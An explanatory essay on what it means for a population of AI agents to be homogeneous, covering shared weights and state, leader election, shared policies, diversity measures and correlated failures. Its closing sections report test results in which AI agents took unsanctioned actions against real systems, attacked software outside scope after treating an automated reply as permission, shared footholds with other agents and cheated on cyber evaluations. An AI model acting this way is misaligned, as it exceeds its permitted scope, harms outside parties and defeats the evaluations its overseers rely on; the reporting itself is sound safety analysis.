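# What counts as a homogeneous population of AI agents

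## What can be the same about two AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and can use tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Companies and researchers now run these agents in groups, sometimes of hundreds, and researchers commonly call a group homogeneous when all its members run on the same model. The label matters in arguments about AI safety because a group can reach an outcome that no member would have reached alone, and people disagree about whether this requires differences in the members' personalities or values, or can also happen among copies of the same agent.

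Two agents that run on the same model may still differ in their instructions, tools, records of the past and luck. Lawyers already find it hard to say whether they count as the same agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the household now has one agent or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. Philosophers consider more possibilities, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to frame the "self" of an AI system, including the weights, the single running instance, the collective and the character. We can study how groups behave without a theory of identity, by listing the things that feed into an action and recording which ones match.

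### How an agent produces an action

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same however many customers the model answers, unless its developer trains it again.

The model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. As Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, write it, the probability of token i is

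P(i) = exp(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ/T)

where wᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator picks. A low temperature piles the probability onto the top-scoring token. Take two candidates whose scores differ by 1: at T = 1 the better one gets about 73 per cent, and at T = 0.5, the value Flint and colleagues use, about 88 per cent. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is sampling, and a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 draws.

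A model by itself only continues text. The software around it, the harness, makes it an agent. Anthropic describes a harness as the system that processes inputs, organises tool calls and returns results, and adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and queries the model. If the model's output calls for a tool, the harness runs the tool, and the result informs the next step. The harness also manages the context, which is all the text the model reads to produce its next output. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness can run on other models too, so the harness and the weights can vary separately.

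Arbel and colleagues list what reaches the model when a user gives it a job: the user's prompt, a long system prompt from the provider (the agent's standing instructions), memories, and instructions for the tools. Because the model's weights do not change, an agent can remember an earlier session only if the harness stored a note about it and puts that note back into the context. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design for personal assistants in which the software inserts two blocks of text at every call to the model, one with the agent's role, style and lasting constraints and another with the conventions of the current project. Knowledge from earlier sessions sits in a separate store. Each agent has its own compartment for memory and persona, so agents that run side by side share none of this material.

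In symbols, an action a is a random draw:

a ~ π_θ(· | s, k, c, m)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the system prompt, k for the tools and their descriptions, m for the memory, and c for the rest of the context (the task, the conversation so far, tool results, and messages from other agents). The model receives s, k, m and c as text, but they have separate symbols because different people and events determine them. The policy, π, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The harness and the temperature are part of π.

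Two agents can also differ in the random draw that selects an action. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, and the policy gives probability 0.6 to a refund and 0.4 to passing the case to a human (invented numbers). The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and issues the refund if the number is below 0.6. If two agents match in every letter of the formula but draw separate random numbers, they take the same action with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they share a random number, they always agree. Each action becomes part of the context for the next step, so once different draws lead to different actions, c differs as well.

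### Four kinds of sameness

Two agents have the *same weights* if they share θ, regardless of what else they share. Strictly, this means identical numbers. Flint and colleagues, for instance, rounded the weights of their open models to four bits to save computing resources. A rounded copy is not quite the model its developer released, but all agents within a population shared the same rounded copy.

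Agents have the *same setup* if the system prompt, tools, harness and sampling settings match too. The setup is everything an operator chooses before the work starts.

Two agents are in the *same state* if they have the same setup and, at a given moment, also the same task, context and memory. The policy then gives both agents the same probabilities for every action. Their setup lasts, but their states can become different within a single sentence.

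Finally, agents have the *same draws* if they are in the same state and also use the same random numbers and arithmetic, so that their outputs are identical. The definition includes arithmetic because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

Each of these includes the ones before it. None of them covers two different models that play the same persona from the same prompt, because such agents share s and perhaps k but have different weights.

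Now take a developer that sells a customer-service agent, and a shoe shop that runs 100 copies of it.

| Situation | Same weights | Same setup | Same state | Same draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop, 100 customers with different questions | yes | yes | no | no |
| One shop, 100 customers send one identical sentence to fresh copies | yes | yes | yes | no |
| As above, with shared random numbers and identical arithmetic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
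| One shop, a week later, each copy with its own memory, one identical sentence | yes | yes | no | no |
| 100 firms, each with its own instructions and tools | yes | no | no | no |

If the copies share random draws, the shop gets the same reply 100 times. If they don't, the shop should expect about 60 refunds and 40 referrals to a human, given the invented probabilities above, even though the copies' files are identical.

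The hardest case is two copies of a shop's agent that have been running for a week. Suppose the harness writes a note after each conversation and adds each copy's notes to that copy's context. One copy has spent the week on lost parcels, the other on customers trying to return worn shoes. Both still use the same configuration file, but they would now handle the same complaint with different contexts, and their probabilities of giving a refund may differ. Whether this happens depends on the memory design. If the harness keeps no notes, every new conversation starts from the same state as on the first morning. If all copies write to and read from one common store, the notes don't create a difference between them, however long they grow.

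If the shop assigns customers to copies at random, the copies are still the same in a weaker sense at the end of the week. Swapping their labels would not change the probability of any possible course of the week. Statisticians call such agents exchangeable. Exchangeable agents can have very different histories by Friday, although each had the same chance of getting any particular history.

When 100 firms, such as a bank, an airline and a shoe shop, deploy agents that run the same model, each firm writes its own system prompt and connects its own tools. A customer who talked to the bank's agent and then to the shoe shop's might never guess that both run the same model.

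### What researchers mean by "homogeneous"

In the loosest use of "homogeneous", agents only need to have the same weights. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes each agent by its base model, system prompt and tools, and calls a team homogeneous if all its agents share a base model. A programmer agent and a reviewer agent with opposite instructions can therefore form a homogeneous team. This definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to examine whether a single agent could play all the parts in turn with less computation by reusing stored results from one part to the next. Such reuse works only if the weights match. Reports of experiments on small groups often use the label "same-model" instead, which is harder to misread.

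Flint and colleagues also call a population homogeneous when all its agents' policies come from one underlying language model, as opposed to a population composed of different models. Their agents play a naming game, in which pairs try to choose the same word. All the agents also share one prompt template and one temperature, which the definition doesn't require. Each agent's memory starts empty and then fills with up to five of its own recent encounters, so the agents share a setup throughout but are in the same state only at the start. In the simulations, an agent's memory determines its probabilities of choosing each word, so agents can differ only in their memories and in the random draws from those probabilities.

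*Heterogeneity in Human-LLM Multiagent Systems* (Marcu, 2026), a master's thesis on simulated search-and-rescue teams, uses "homogeneous" more strictly. It describes the usual default as a homogeneous team of identical agents, and its own homogeneous teams share a model, the prompts for planning and reasoning, and the same middling levels of vision, strength and medical skill. The thesis calls a team cognitively heterogeneous if its agents run on one model but have different planning and reasoning prompts. Such a team is still homogeneous under the definition in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. Marcu also points out that agents that start out identical become different as each adds its own experiences to its memory.

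In social simulation, where language-model agents stand in for people, "homogeneous" often describes how agents behave rather than how they are built. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses homogeneity for agents that share similar behaviours. It separates input heterogeneity, the diversity of the personas a researcher assigns, from output heterogeneity, the diversity of what the agents do. Either can occur without the other. A researcher can write 100 personas, from a retired miner to a student nurse, and get 100 nearly interchangeable answers. The shoe shop's copies have no input heterogeneity, but their refund decisions may vary a good deal. The paper treats whether each agent behaves like a human being as a separate question, since agents that are each realistic may still all behave alike.

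Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents through reward, has a more exact vocabulary. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five types of heterogeneity: in what agents observe, in how the environment affects them, in how they affect it, in their objectives, and in their policies. Two agents differ in policy if they can observe or do different things, or if at least one observation exists for which their action probabilities differ. They measure the size of such a difference as

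dᵢⱼ = ∫ D[πᵢ(· | x) ‖ πⱼ(· | x)] p(x) dx

that is, the distance D between the two agents' probabilities in a situation x, averaged over situations according to how often each comes up. The comparison is between probabilities in the same situation, never between single actions in different ones. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes a similar point about decision rules for people: one common policy can prescribe different actions simply because people are in different observed states, and this does not yet make the population heterogeneous.

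Apply the formula to the shoe shop after its week, and the answer turns on what belongs in x. If x includes the memory, all 100 copies have the same policy and the distance between any two is zero. They only find themselves in different situations. If x covers the customer's message alone, then copy i has a policy of its own,

πᵢ(· | c) = π_θ(· | s, k, c, mᵢ)

and the distance can be positive. Mathematics does not settle whether a week of notes is part of the agent or part of its circumstances. For people, most of us would say that experience becomes part of who someone is, at least eventually. With an agent whose operator can delete the notes in a second, the intuition is less firm.

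*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) compares agents by their roles in a game, not their internals. Two agents have the same structural type if swapping them, and relabelling states, actions and observations to match, swaps the values accordingly for every possible set of policies. A system is structurally homogeneous if all its agents have the same type. Two copies of one model can therefore have different types, for example if the shop rewards them for different things, and agents running different models can have the same type if their roles are symmetrical. Agents that behave differently under one particular set of policies may still have the same type. The theory also assumes that agents randomise independently, which rules out a shared random seed. In the refund example, independent draws give two refunds with probability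 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while a shared random number gives two refunds with probability 0.6. No pair of independent policies can make the agents always match while leaving each decision uncertain.

### Which sameness a claim about misalignment needs

When someone reports that a homogeneous population became misaligned, both adjectives need explaining. In AI safety, "misaligned" usually means that a system pursues something its developers or users do not want. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean that a group's outcome diverges from its members' individual preferences. They compare an agent's individual bias, which is its preference for one word over an equivalent one before any interaction, with collective bias, which is the additional imbalance that interaction produces. They state that this notion is internal to the game and does not directly correspond to misalignment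 with human values. A group could show it by settling on a harmless word. In the populations where they report it, the agents share weights and setup, but their states differ after the first encounters.

The opposite claim, that misalignment requires agents with different personalities or values, is harder to make precise because personality and values could belong to several parts of the formula. If they are dispositions that training put into the weights, agents with the same weights do not differ in them, and one clear case of misalignment in a same-weights population would refute the claim. If an assigned persona counts as a personality, that case is weak evidence unless the system prompts match too, so the test needs agents with the same setup. According to Arbel and colleagues, goals do not reliably follow a model or an instance, and a cluster of copies may have identical goals, competing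 goals or a mix, so shared weights would not be enough to settle the question under either definition.

Someone might also say that what a copy has picked up in its notes has become part of its values. Then agents with the same setup would count as the same only if they were also in the same state, and interacting agents can stop being in the same state the first time their random draws differ. A defender of the claim could go further and count any difference in behaviour as a difference in personality. That would make the claim nearly impossible to refute, since any group whose members ever acted differently would satisfy it, including 100 copies that differ only in their random numbers.

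## What theory says about agents that run the same program

Computer scientists studied identical copies of a program long before language models existed. One of their oldest problems is leader election. A network of processors has to single out one member, for example to coordinate the others, and every processor must record whether it is the leader. If the processors have different serial numbers, the one with the highest number can become the leader. Angluin (1980) proved in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* that if identical processors without serial numbers form a ring and make no random choices, no program can guarantee that they elect a leader.

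### Electing a leader among identical processors

The textbook chapter *Leader Election* gives a short proof for processors that work in rounds. In each round, every processor sends messages to its neighbours, receives messages and does a computation. All the processors start in the same state and run the same program, so they all send and receive the same messages. They then do the same computation and end the round in the same state as each other. The same is true of every later round, so if one processor ever declares itself the leader, all the others do so at the same time.

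Angluin's argument, which Itai and Rodeh (1990) retell in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, uses a ring of four processors in which opposite processors are always in the same state. Whenever one becomes a leader, the opposite one does too, so the election produces two leaders or never ends. This is true even if every processor knows the size of the ring.

In *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, Fokkink makes the symmetry argument for networks without a common clock. Messages can then arrive in different orders, and some orders might put the processors in different states. But a program that guarantees a leader has to work for every order, including those that keep the processors in identical states. The shape of the network matters more than the order of messages. The computer scientist Aspnes notes that on a line, processors that can tell left from right can each identify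 themselves by their distance from the left end.

Angluin's processors never differ in their random draws, because their program makes none. Itai and Rodeh give each processor its own random number generator, which makes it possible to choose a leader. Their simplest method works in phases. When k processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/k. Every candidate sends a token around the ring, and all processors count the tokens that pass. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase, and if there are none, the same k processors repeat the phase.

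With four processors, the chance of exactly one candidate in the first phase is 4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 42 per cent, and the chance of none is about 32 per cent. The average number of phases stays below 2.72 however large the ring is, and for large rings Itai and Rodeh put it at about 2.44. The processors need to know the size of the ring. If they don't, they can only find it with some chance of error.

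The processors also have to draw their random numbers separately. If they all used the same numbers, then in every phase either all or none of them would become candidates, and the election would never end.

Once there is a leader, Fokkink adds, every other processor can get a name too. On a ring, the leader could send a counter around, and each processor could take the next number as its name. The processors could then use these numbers to divide up any job, even though they all run the same program and started in the same state.

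### One policy for a whole team

The same problem comes up when researchers train teams of agents by reward. Training is faster if all agents share one policy, because each agent then learns from the experience of all. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how sharing a policy can hurt the team's performance. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1 once, without communicating. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and earns nothing otherwise.

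If each agent can have its own policy, the team earns 1 every time. Now suppose that all agents share a policy and receive identical inputs. The policy can only set a single probability, θ, with which every agent chooses 0. If the agents draw independently, each winning pattern has probability θ^(n/2) × (1−θ)^(n/2), and there are two of them, so the expected reward is

J(θ) = 2[θ(1−θ)]^(n/2)

The product θ(1−θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best possible expected reward is therefore 2 × (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ. Four agents get 1/8 of the optimum and ten agents get 1/512. If the agents also shared their random numbers, they would all make the same choice and earn nothing.

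The loss comes from the agents' identical inputs, although Kuba and colleagues present it as a drawback of sharing parameters (the learned weights). If we add each agent's index i, a number from 1 to n, to its input, a single policy with the same weights for every agent can choose 0 when i is at most n/2 and 1 otherwise. The team then earns 1 every time.

The loss also depends on how strict the reward is. If any even split counted as a win, four coin-tossing agents would win 37.5 per cent of the time and 100 agents about 8 per cent of the time. Under the original rule, 100 agents would practically never win.

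Memory can take the place of an index if the team plays repeatedly. Suppose the shared policy is to repeat your last choice if it earned a reward and to toss a coin otherwise. Four agents need eight rounds on average to hit a winning pattern, and they earn 1 in every round after that. They have the same setup, but the record each keeps of its own past coin tosses holds them in their different parts. For 20 agents the average wait is more than 500,000 rounds, so large teams would do better to communicate.

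Learning may not get a team out of such a trap. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that when all agents receive the same payoff, and small changes to their shared strategy cannot improve it, no single agent can improve the payoff by changing its strategy alone. In the game above, if three of the four agents toss coins, the team wins with probability 1/8 whatever the fourth does. But if all four change together and take different parts, they win every time. Emmons and colleagues find broad classes of games in which strategies that involve chance are unstable in this way when several agents change at once.

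In practice, the loss from a shared policy is often small or absent. Kuba and colleagues report that methods with shared parameters win every match on most maps of a benchmark based on the computer game StarCraft II, even on maps where the units differ. On simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, their own method, which doesn't share parameters, did better, probably because a leg and an arm need different policies more than two StarCraft units do. Its lead grew with the number of agents.

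*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out which rewards favour a division of labour. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One formula turns the efforts on each task into a score, and another turns the scores into the team's reward. For example, with two agents and two tasks, each task's score might be the larger of the two efforts on it, and the team's reward the lower of the two scores. If both agents must divide their effort in the same way, they do best with an even split, which earns a reward of 1/2. If each agent takes a different task, the reward is 1. But if each task's score is the average of the two efforts, specialising earns no more than an even split.

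In general, they prove that specialists do better when a task's score rises as effort on it is concentrated in fewer agents, unless the best plan for identical agents is to put everyone on one task. If the score rises as effort is spread more evenly, specialists have no advantage. In their simulations, separate policies lost their advantage as the agents were able to observe more, because agents with identical networks could then behave differently.

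### Robots with different bodies and different behaviour

*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of heterogeneity in robot teams. A team is physically heterogeneous if at least one robot differs from the others in its hardware or physical limits, such as its sensors or mass. It is behaviourally heterogeneous if at least one robot differs in its software or behavioural model, so that two robots can respond differently to the same input. Robots that differ in behaviour may still have the same objective, or they may have different ones. For example, two physically identical drones can share the objective of surveying a site while one observes it from far away and the other close up.

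Bettini and colleagues define behavioural heterogeneity more narrowly than the everyday sense, which covers any measurable difference in what the members of a group do. Two robots that share a policy are behaviourally homogeneous by this definition, and would be by Hu and colleagues' measure of policy differences, even if one moves and the other stands still. Bettini and colleagues call such differences in behaviour apparent heterogeneity. These differences can arise because the input includes an index for each robot, or because the policy infers a robot's role from what the robot observes.

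In one simulation, a heavy robot and a light robot are rewarded for the speed of the faster robot, minus the energy they use. The best plan is for the light robot to move and the heavy one to stay still. With a shared policy, both start by pushing equally hard. The light robot picks up speed faster, so the two observe different speeds, and the policy then gives them different commands. Something similar may happen with software agents. Two copies that issue the same command with different access rights get different replies, which become part of their contexts.

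Robots with identical bodies can do this too. Bettini and colleagues placed two of them at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, with two recesses in the middle, so one had to give way for both to reach their goals. Robots with a shared policy learned to decide which one from their positions and velocities, but this took about 300 training iterations, compared with 20 for robots with separate policies. When the researchers moved the policies to real robots, the shared policy finished only 5 of 10 runs within a minute. Real velocity measurements are noisy, and the robots kept swapping roles near the middle. The separate policies worked as well as they had in simulation.

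A shared policy fails completely if nothing in the input reveals the difference that matters. In another task, a large and a small robot, joined by a rigid link, had to pass through a large and a small gap. The robots' observations did not include their sizes, and with a shared policy they never got through.

These results are about small networks that control wheels and forces, whereas a language model can read "you are the one who gives way" in its prompt and act on it immediately. But if the harness shortens an agent's context and deletes the message that assigned the role, the agent may act as if it never had one.

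### Measuring how differently agents behave

The same researchers (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) also propose a number for the behavioural heterogeneity of a team in *System Neural Diversity*. They begin with a behavioural distance d(i, j) between two agents, which is an average over situations, like the distance that Hu and colleagues use. They get the situations by running the team several times and collecting everything that any agent observed.

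For the distance at a single observation they use the Wasserstein metric, which is the lowest cost of moving the probability from where one policy puts it to where the other does. If two robots choose their speeds from bell curves of equal width, this is just the difference between the average speeds. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average distance over all pairs of agents:

SND = 2/(n(n−1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j

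Suppose robots A and B choose speeds that average 1 metre per second and robot C chooses speeds that average 4, whatever they observe, with the same spread around the average for all three. The distance is 0 between A and B, 3 between A and C, and 3 between B and C, so the SND, which is their average, is 2.

If all agents are equally far from each other in behaviour, adding another one at the same distance leaves the SND unchanged. Adding agents that duplicate existing ones lowers it. In a navigation task with two goals, Bettini and colleagues measured an SND of 1.49 for two robots assigned to different goals, and 0.81 for eight robots with four assigned to each goal. An older measure, hierarchic social entropy, rose from 1.49 to 1.91 over the same experiments. Both teams contain two kinds of behaviour, so the more useful measure depends on whether we care about the variety of behaviours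 or how much a typical pair differs.

Agents that share a policy have an SND of zero if all their inputs count as observations. The robots in the corridor would score zero even while one waited and the other drove past. Bettini and colleagues therefore apply the measure only to teams whose agents do not share parameters. For copies of a language model that keep their own notes, the score depends on whether the notes count as part of the agent, as it did in the shoe shop. The Wasserstein metric also requires a distance between actions. Speeds already have one, but someone would have to decide how far a refund is from a referral to a human.

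### Exchangeable copies and independent copies

An SND of zero also doesn't determine whether copies fail one at a time or all at once. Copies are independent if knowing what some of them did doesn't help us predict what the others will do. Exchangeable copies, whose labels we can swap without changing any probability, need not be independent. In Itai and Rodeh's election, each of four processors has a 1/4 chance of winning, but once we know that one has won, we know the other three have lost.

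Take 1,000 exchangeable copies that each misbehave on a given day with probability p = 0.01. On average, 10 copies misbehave per day, whether or not they are independent. To find out how much the number varies, let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i misbehaves and 0 otherwise. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1−p). If any two copies have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρp(1−p). The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances:

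Var = np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

If the copies are independent, ρ is 0, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. The probability that more than 30 copies misbehave in a day is then less than one in a million. If ρ is 0.1, the bracket grows to 100.9 and the standard deviation to about 32. Even a weak correlation matters in a large population because ρ is multiplied by n−1.

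In the extreme case, ρ is 1. Suppose all copies read the same news and misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in it, which happens on 1 per cent of days. Each copy still misbehaves with probability 0.01, and the average is still 10 per day. But on 99 days out of 100 no copy misbehaves, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do. Someone who examined a single copy could not tell this population from the independent one.

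The correlation doesn't determine how bad the worst day is, either. Many different populations of 1,000 copies could have a ρ of about 0.1. In one, something raises every copy's probability of misbehaving to 11 per cent on 9 per cent of days, and the probability is zero on other days. About 110 copies then misbehave on a bad day. In another, all 1,000 copies misbehave on one day in a thousand, and on other days they misbehave independently with a probability of 0.9 per cent. The number of misbehaving copies per day has nearly the same average and variance in both populations. If it takes 500 copies to do serious damage, this practically never happens in the first population and happens about once every three years in the second.

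Failures become correlated across copies of a model when something that varies from day to day, such as a news item or a faulty tool, affects many copies at once. Shared weights make the copies more likely to respond to it in the same way, but they don't make failures correlated by themselves. If all the copies are in the same known state and each samples its action separately, their actions are independent, even though each copy has the same probability of taking any given action.

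Testers who run a thousand copies on one prompt get a good estimate of how often the copies misbehave on that prompt, but learn almost nothing about other prompts. If a trigger for misbehaviour is present in 1 per cent of situations, a tester who tries 50 random situations will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, however many copies run in each. With 300 situations, the chance of missing it falls to about 5 per cent.

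Correlations can also be negative. In an election with exactly one winner among n processors, ρ is −1/(n−1), so the bracket in the formula is zero and the number of leaders never varies. Exchangeable copies can thus depart from independence in either direction, toward division of labour when the correlation is negative and toward mass failure when it is positive.

### From processors to language-model agents

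A group of identical agents can end up with one leader and the rest as followers through a random draw and a few messages, as Itai and Rodeh's processors do. So when an AI agent gives orders to other copies of itself, an observer can't conclude that it had different values from the rest, though it may have.

However, Itai and Rodeh wrote a program to elect one leader, and every processor followed it exactly. Agents that run on a language model usually have no such program. They would have to arrive at a convention as they work, and we can't predict from the theory how often they do, or whether they would use it for anything harmful. We have to observe real agents to find out whether roles arise among them.

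Angluin's impossibility result also seldom applies to these agents, because it requires perfect symmetry. Their harness may give them names, they work on different tickets, and one of them reads the shared message board a second before the others. Any of these differences can serve as an index. To stop copies from taking on different roles, an operator would have to remove all such differences as well as separate random draws, which is hardly practical.

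Giving copies different roles doesn't make their failures independent. Suppose a company has one copy do a job and another check it, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. The chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1−p), where p is each copy's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the copies are independent, that chance is 1 in 10,000. If ρ is 0.1, it is about 11 in 10,000, and if ρ is 1, the checker adds no protection. Telling the checker to look for mistakes might lower ρ, since it then reads a different prompt, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

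The formula also takes p and ρ as given. Among agents that talk to each other, both can change because one copy's output becomes part of another's context. A copy that posts a bad idea on a shared board may make every reader more likely to act on it, so copies that were independent in the morning may be strongly correlated by evening. We can't calculate ρ just from knowing that the copies share weights, so someone has to measure it.

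## Repeated runs of one model and comparisons between models

Researchers can measure how much copies of one model vary by giving them all the same prompt and comparing the results. They can then run a different model in the same setup to see how much the weights matter. Text is the easiest thing to compare, but for safety we mostly care about what an agent does, and two agents can do the same thing using different words.

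### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of 0.1, if there are only two possible tokens and one scores 1 higher than the other, the higher-scoring token gets 99.995 per cent of the probability. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. Copies in the same state should then write the same text.

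Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, found in 2025 that repeated runs of one model on the same prompt often don't produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the company ran a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the runs placed Feynman's birth in Queens, New York, and 8 in New York City.

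The cause is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits of any number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model computes many long sums for every token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

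The order of addition changes because a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. A customer who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different answers because more people were using the service the second time. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that the load on a server varies all the time, whereas a model's computation usually contains no step that depends on the order in which parallel processors finish. Programmers had often blamed that order for the different answers.

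Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. After this, all 1,000 runs produced the same text. The change slows the software, which can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. In one of the company's tests, a job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS has since built the method into SGLang, its software for running models.

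Without such a remedy, setting the temperature to zero only makes differences rarer.

### How small differences add up

Rare differences between runs still matter in a long text, and agents that work on a task for hours write far more than 10,000 tokens. Suppose two runs have matched so far and diverge at each new token with probability 0.001 (an invented number). The chance that they still match after n tokens is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent after 100 tokens, 37 per cent after 1,000, and 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

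With ordinary sampling, runs diverge much sooner. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 at every step, two independent runs choose the same token at a given step about 90 per cent of the time, and the chance that they match for 50 tokens in a row is below 1 per cent.

The difference in wording may be trivial. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Runs can also reach the same result in very different ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and had models try to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and the median was about 15 hours, so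 the runs are very unlikely to have all followed the same steps.

On another of AISI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in only 2 of 10 attempts, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. If p is the probability of success, two independent runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1−p)². That is 68 per cent for p = 0.2 and falls to 50 per cent for p = 0.5. Copies of a model therefore disagree most about tasks that are neither easy nor hopeless for it. (Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that p is 1, either. A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would manage them about once in 20 tries.)

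### Misconduct in some runs and not in others

AISI's tests also provide rates of misconduct. In July 2026 its staff noticed that some of the agents they were testing had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous behaviour.

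AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. It counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine Mythos 5 runs were involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
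|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8 per cent doesn't describe any of these models well. Mythos 5's rate was 21 per cent, though with 43 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. The other five models had about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are quite possible for a model that misbehaves a quarter of the time.

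All 43 runs of Mythos 5 used the same weights, and AISI identified no unsanctioned action in 34 of them. We can't attribute the difference between runs to sampling alone, because the setup also varied. The runs used two different networks, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks this mistake contributed to the unsanctioned actions, but agents also took such actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

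The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity. The incident therefore provides less statistical evidence than 19 separate decisions would, so the plausible range for Mythos 5 should be wider than the one above, which assumes independent runs.

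AISI then built a simulation to look for the same kind of misconduct without touching live systems, and published the results on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

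Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. According to AISI, the test's main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation.

At these rates, if runs are independent, two runs of Astra have a 59 per cent chance (0.292² + 0.708²) of matching, meaning that both or neither contain a completed attack. A run of Astra matches a run of GPT-5.5 71 per cent of the time, because GPT-5.5 didn't attack. Judged by matches, Astra would seem more similar to GPT-5.5 than to itself. A measure of policy difference avoids this mistake, since it is zero for two copies of Astra in the same state, while Astra's attack rate is 29.2 percentage points above GPT-5.5's.

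### When the rate hides the situation

A rate over many tasks may not show whether copies of a model differ by chance or because their tasks differ. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI looked for runs in which a model broke the rules of a cybersecurity test or went outside its scope to reach the goal. Every model did so at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates across 475 runs per model as 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

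GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only about six runs, which could easily be due to chance, but the gap of about 30 runs between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to explain that way. AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. It found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. The models also cheated in different ways, so models with similar rates may still behave differently. Some attempts were attacks on systems other than the target, for example, while others were internet searches for a solution.

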